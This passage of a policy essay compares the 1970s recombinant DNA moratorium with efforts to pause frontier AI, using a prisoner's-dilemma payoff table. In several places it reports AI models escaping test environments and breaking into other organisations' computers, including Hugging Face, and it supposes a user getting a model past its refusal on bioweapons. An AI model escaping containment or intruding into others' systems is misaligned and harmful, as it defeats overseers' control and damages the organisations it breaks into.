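Many of the governments that want more control over AI have also joined American efforts to speed it up. In June 2026 the United States and 34 other countries signed a joint statement in favour of AI-led growth, compared with the 20 countries behind the September call. Germany, Kazakhstan and the Netherlands joined the American-led technology partnership that organised the growth statement, and three months later their leaders signed the call for control. A country can want both growth and safety, but these governments will have to choose when a safety rule would delay a product, and a declaration does not bind them to choose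 safety.

The European Commission can now fine the makers of general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act, which Commission President Ursula von der Leyen called "a blueprint for the whole world" in 2023. A government that thinks its own law is the right approach has less reason to negotiate a new global one. But in 2026 the EU postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk uses of AI by 16 months. Those requirements are separate from the ones for makers of the most powerful models.

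European law also matches the Beijing signers' recommendation that access to a market depend on following the rules. David Lametti, Canada's ambassador to the UN, suggested in September that smaller countries could do the same by combining their markets. "If you want to sell your products," he told developers, "you have to make it safe". No group of countries outside the EU has yet made this a rule for frontier models.

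## What explains the differences between the two fields?

Unlike the biologists' recommendations, the AI researchers' statements have not so far become binding rules. In *Gene editing scientists slowed down for safety*, an October 2026 report for the American broadcaster NPR, Fountain (2026) asked whether AI leaders could follow the biologists' example. He described the AI leaders' difficulty as a collective action problem. But biologists had the same difficulty in 1974, so a full explanation has to cover how they overcame it.

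### A pause in numbers

Suppose two laboratories must each decide whether to pause some risky work. If both pause, each gets 3, because the work becomes safer and neither falls behind. If both proceed, each gets 2. If only one proceeds, it takes the lead and gets 4, while the other gets 0. The table shows what one laboratory gets, with and without a penalty for proceeding.

| What the laboratory does | If the other pauses | If the other proceeds |
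|---|---|---|
| Pauses | 3 | 0 |
| Proceeds | 4 | 2 |
| Proceeds and pays a penalty of 3 | 1 | −1 |

Without a penalty, each laboratory does better by proceeding, whether the other holds back (4 instead of 3) or proceeds (2 instead of 0). Both therefore proceed and get 2, although each would have gotten 3 if both had held back. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the term to the AI companies.

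A penalty of 3, such as a lost grant, makes pausing better in both columns, so neither laboratory has to trust the other. The penalty works even on a laboratory that thinks the danger is imaginary. Such a laboratory might value a joint pause at only 1.5 and prefer that everyone proceed, but it would still pause, because it would get 1.5 rather than 1 if the other laboratory paused, and 0 rather than −1 if the other proceeded.

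Any penalty above 2 would be enough. A penalty between 1 and 2 is enough only if each laboratory expects the other to pause. At 1.5, for example, a laboratory that proceeds gets 2.5 if its rival pauses, less than the 3 it would get by pausing too. If its rival proceeds, it gets 0.5 by proceeding, more than the 0 it would get by pausing. A mild penalty therefore cannot start a pause, though it can sustain one that people already believe in.

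The penalty also has to grow with the reward for proceeding alone. If that reward were 20 instead of 4, the penalty would have to exceed 17. If only half of violators were caught, a penalty of 3 would deter only as much as a certain penalty of 1.5.

The example also helps explain why AI companies' leaders call for restraint while they keep training models. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know that this was "just another bid for regulatory capture". But a company that sincerely wanted a joint pause would also refuse to stop first. In the example, it gets 2 now, would get 3 under a rule that bound everyone, and would get 0 by stopping alone. Sacks may be right about the companies' motives, but their refusal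 to stop first is weak evidence that he is.

### One dominant funder

David Baltimore, one of the organisers of the 1975 conference, told Grace that the NIH provided more than 90% of research funding at the time. Two private funders, the American Cancer Society and the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, agreed to follow its lead, so a biologist who rejected the rules had almost no other source of funding. AI developers get their money from customers and investors, who have no comparable reason to require caution.

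This is probably the best single explanation for why university laboratories obeyed the guidelines after 1976. It does not easily explain why the 1974 moratorium seems to have held in the United States without any funding penalty, or why, as Grace reports, biotechnology companies that could legally ignore the guidelines followed them more rigorously than most academic laboratories.

Concern for reputation was probably a large part of why scientists observed the moratorium. Eleven prominent scientists had signed the letter, and many of the people tempted to ignore it would need their good opinion later. An academic also had little to gain from a secret breach, because the reward for an experiment came from publishing it. The insulin researchers at UCSF may have got around this in 1977, but they had to repeat their work first. In the terms of the example, disapproval was perhaps a penalty of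 1.5, which was enough because a public letter from the leaders of the field gave everyone a reason to expect that the others would stop.

The pause letter of 2023 did not create that expectation, since even its signers mostly doubted that companies would stop.

The biologists could also expect the wait to end, since the 1974 letter called for a meeting early the next year. James Watson's change of mind suggests how much this mattered. He signed the letter, but later recalled being depressed about Asilomar because he could not tell whether the delay would last six months or several years. However, a foreseeable end does not explain the difference by itself, because the pause proposed in the 2023 letter also had one, after six months.

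The moratorium was also narrow. Baltimore later explained that the committee had pressed hardest on the experiments that people would readily agree were dangerous. Most biologists could therefore comply and continue most of their work, whereas an AI company that stopped training larger models would be giving up its main project.

### Why the biotechnology companies complied

The claim about companies warrants some caution because Grace bases it largely on interviews with two of the conference's organisers, Paul Berg and Baltimore, four decades after the event.

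The reasons they gave are plausible, though. Berg thought that companies with laboratories and factories in towns would have faced pickets and closure if their neighbours had learned that they were ignoring the guidelines. Baltimore mentioned the threat of bad publicity and respect for the experts who gave the advice. The Food and Drug Administration gave companies a further reason to comply by approving only products made under the guidelines.

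Berg also said that company scientists were far behind academics, and that for the first five or ten years most corporate laboratories had nobody who understood the recombinant DNA technique. His own department ran a programme to teach them. Genentech was an exception, but most companies could not yet do the work that the rules delayed. In AI the companies are ahead of academics, so a strict rule would delay work already under way.

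The geneticist George Church told Grace that the recommendations were "not very hard" to follow. The idea that scientists complied because it was easy fits the recent behaviour of AI developers quite well. Developers have accepted measures that cost little compared with a training run, such as stronger isolation during tests and desks for outside evaluators, but they have weakened their promises to pause, and pausing could lose them their position in the market.

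### Did specific rules make the difference?

The table compares how much of an enforceable rule each of five texts contains. The first row describes the 1975 recommendations as the NIH enforced them from 1976, because the scientists' own statement included no penalty.

| Text | Act named | Safeguard named | Responsible party | Checker | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA rules, 1975–76 | Classes of experiment, such as copying animal-virus DNA in bacteria | A grade of laboratory and a type of host | The lead researcher | University committee and NIH | Loss of NIH grants |
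| Asilomar AI Principles, 2017 | A few, such as cutting corners on safety standards | "Strict" measures, without examples | "Teams developing AI systems", in one principle | None, except for AI in court decisions | None |
| Extinction statement, 2023 | None | None | None | None | None |
| Beijing red lines, 2024 | Five, such as building a system that can copy itself without human approval | Registration, and evidence that systems stay within the lines | Developers and governments | International auditors | Loss of access to world markets |
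| Containment letter, October 2026 | Developing, deploying or testing "cyber-capable" models | Air-gapping by default | The organisations doing the work | A new body that records failures | None |

A regulator can enforce a rule only if it is specific enough for someone to break. *The Asilomar genetics conference offers hints for AI ethics*, a 2023 Quartz commentary, concluded that AI had only principles and needed industry-wide agreement on which research was hazardous and how to limit it.

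But specific wording is not enough. The Beijing scientists filled in every column, yet the auditors they wanted do not exist and no government has made their red lines binding. In biology, the scientists filled in the first columns and an existing institution filled in the last two.

OpenAI's delay of its Astra model suggests that a precise rule can change a company's conduct even without an agency like the NIH to enforce it, at least when the company wrote the rule itself.

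### Is AI research too large a field?

The astronomer Martin Rees, whom Grace quotes, wrote in 2003 that a voluntary consensus would be far harder to reach than in 1975 because the scientific community was larger and more competitive. This is true of AI research as a whole, which involves many thousands of people, but much less true of work on the most advanced models. Only six companies signed the White House accord of September 2026, far fewer than the number of laboratories that could join DNA in 1975. If having few participants were enough to make a pause easier, frontier developers should have found one easier than the biologists did.

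The biologists could see more of each other's work than AI developers can. Quartz notes that most of the biologists worked in public institutions, where they could meet and speak openly, whereas AI companies keep their training methods secret. A company can also earn money from a model without revealing when or how it was trained, so a hidden training run is worth more to a company than a hidden experiment was to an academic.

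In June 2026, Anthropic said that a pause would hold only if the leading laboratories joined and could credibly show that they had slowed, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told the magazine that there was "zero chance" of a slowdown, since "Elon Musk would never slow down". Musk endorsed the idea three months later. But an endorsement is easy to give, and without a way to verify a slowdown, Giansiracusa could still be right about what Musk's company does.

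### Money came first in AI

The prize for proceeding is now very large. Axios reports that roughly 40% of the American stock market is tied to expectations about AI, and that a record third of the country's wealth depends on those shares. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) notes that Anthropic expected to tell investors it was pursuing a $30 trillion market. This matches the case in the example where the prize is 20 and a penalty of 3 no longer works.

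Biology adopted restraints despite commercial stakes, but it did so before its industry had grown. The NIH issued its guidelines in 1976, the year Genentech was founded. Berg believed that commercial interests then ended the push for stricter rules. He recalled a senator from Arkansas who wanted to prohibit the research, and said such proposals disappeared once Genentech sold shares and politicians saw an industry they might harm. AI was already a large industry when scientists began to ask for binding limits. If Berg was right, this timing explains much of the difference between the two fields.

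Amodei (2026) agrees in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom. Anthropic's answer has been a "race to the top", in which companies compete to be safer. That would work if customers paid enough extra for safety to make neglecting it unprofitable. The companies' retreat from their pause pledges suggests that customers do not pay nearly enough yet.

### Lawyers and legislators

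Fear of outsiders clearly influenced the biologists. Roger Dworkin, the law professor who spoke at Asilomar, recalled that points lawyers would have thought basic struck the scientists as "novel, shocking and frightening". Richard Roblin, one of the organisers, observed that some then became willing to accept modest regulation, preferably from the NIH, which already supported them.

AI executives have similar fears. Berkowitz suggests that putting safety ahead of growth may be their only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. Senator Bernie Sanders, for example, proposed forcing a pause and making the most advanced AI illegal. The executives endorsed a slower pace 51 days before the midterm elections, when members of Congress were demanding action.

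The threat of legislation seems to have made people in both fields more cooperative. In place of legislation, the biologists accepted supervision by an agency that could punish them, while the AI companies signed an accord with no formal enforcement mechanism, under a president who opposes robust regulation. The threat is also weaker when the companies can reasonably doubt that the government will carry it out.

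### Rivalry between states

Amodei writes that if American companies slow down by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects will pull ahead and create a serious security risk. With a six-month lead, for example, the companies could tolerate a four-month delay but not an eight-month one.

This is a serious argument against a long pause by one country, but a weak reason to neglect precautions that cause little delay. Disconnecting a model from the internet during a dangerous test, for example, does not use up a six-month lead.

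The biologists also had a Cold War rival, and Soviet weapons researchers later used recombinant DNA. But the NIH had little reason to think that safer work on gut bacteria would weaken the United States. In AI, the governments best placed to punish a reckless developer also want that developer to win. Alex Zhao, an OpenAI researcher quoted by Axios, compared the race to the Manhattan Project and warned that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks. In the numerical example, the funder would gain when its own laboratory proceeds, and so would hesitate to impose the penalty.

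### Disagreement about the danger

The biologists also disagreed. Berg told Grace that members of his committee thought the experiments probably carried little or no risk, but that none could say the risk was zero. Watson later wrote that he would not spend a penny to find out whether the feared diseases existed. The rules held anyway because people only had to agree on precautions, and many accepted modest ones as insurance.

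In 2015 Grace thought it important that famous biologists had led the effort on recombinant DNA, whereas AI researchers rarely led the work on AI risk. That difference has mostly disappeared since Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio began signing statements. But the statements have not become rules, so a lack of eminent supporters cannot be the main obstacle.

Disagreement does more harm when the proposed remedy requires greater sacrifices. Someone who agrees with Yann LeCun that the recent security incidents were mainly engineering failures could accept better containment but would have no reason to accept a moratorium.

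### Who could play the NIH's part?

The NIH controlled funding that nearly every laboratory needed, and it could refuse an experiment before it began. Most proposals for governing AI have only one of these features.

Governments could use access to their markets in place of grants, as the Beijing scientists and Noema have suggested. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis proposed a standards body that would develop tests of AI risk and evaluate new models before their broad release, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Both ideas could give developers a strong reason to comply, but a check just before a model reaches the market may come too late. Fortune (2026) reports that one of the two OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face was an unreleased research system, which a body that examined only finished products would not have seen.

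Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, has suggested a "technology stability board". As Riehl describes it, the board would regulate testing and evaluation as well as release, and would include a system for reporting incidents. It would cover the stage at which last summer's break-ins happened, but Solomon would still need to persuade the countries where the developers are based.

*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) describes how incident reporting could work. Before releasing a frontier system, a developer would write a "national security case" explaining why the system was safe. Any event that weakened a claim in that case would count as an incident, and the developer would have to tell a government agency within 24 hours. Suppose a company had claimed that its model always refuses to help with biological weapons, and a user found a way to make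 it comply. The company would have to report this even if nobody had built a weapon, and the agency could coordinate an emergency response.

A law could apply earlier, during training. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes principles for American legislation, which Mowshowitz (2026) examines in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. The principles include compulsory risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators with the same access as employees, and a speed limit to prevent AI systems from fully taking over their own improvement. The speed limit comes closest to the power the NIH had, because a regulator could use it to stop work before a dangerous model existed.

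Karpf objects to who is proposing this plan. He agrees that competition makes AI more dangerous, but he points out that Anthropic is winning the race that Amodei, its chief executive, wants to slow, and he doubts that the industry should regulate itself. His objection is stronger against rules that companies run themselves than against a law, which Congress could write without following Amodei's draft. But limits on the pace of AI development do tend to favor whichever company is ahead when they take effect.

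The most ambitious candidate is a treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes one that would halt dangerous advances in AI while keeping today's safe applications available. Unlike national laws, an agreement that included both the United States and China would remove the fear of losing a lead, but it would also be by far the hardest candidate to achieve.

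For now, the US government is the closest equivalent to the NIH for frontier AI. Its export controls led Anthropic to suspend two models in 2026, so it can already impose a meaningful penalty on companies. It can also obstruct other countries' checks, as it did until 11 October by blocking American laboratories from giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access to their models for safety testing. Europe may not press for a new international body, since the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, told Reuters in October that the AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue systems.

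### Is it the wrong comparison?

Recombinant DNA may simply have been an easier problem. The biologists feared particular organisms that somebody could make with known steps and existing equipment. A new germ would have been a familiar kind of threat, and doctors already knew about gloves and quarantine. Grace considered AI risk more novel, because people worry about unfamiliar outcomes, such as total unemployment or government by machines, for which nobody has a standard response. Berg and Baltimore also doubted that their model would work for questions that are not mainly scientific, such as the dispute over embryonic stem cells.

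However, Grace found that the biologists' risks were not obviously simpler to evaluate, since people in both fields relied on speculation and on knowledge outside their own expertise. Janet Mertz, the graduate student whose project started the argument, gave up recombinant DNA work because she did not want to be responsible for even a one in 10<sup>30</sup> chance of disaster. Grace's point has grown stronger since she wrote. By 2026 AI models had escaped from test environments and broken into other organisations' computers, so on this one hazard AI scientists have better evidence of danger than the biologists had in 1975.

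The objection that AI risks extend beyond the laboratory is harder to answer. One working group at Asilomar did consider insulin factories, and recommended that companies use only bacteria shown to be harmless even if they escaped. But an insulin company sells the purified hormone and keeps the bacteria in its tanks, whereas an AI company sells access to the model itself, and a developer that publishes a model's weights lets anyone copy and alter it. The 1975 rules are therefore a good guide to how developers should contain a model while they build and test it, but a much weaker guide to what they should do about the people who use it afterwards.
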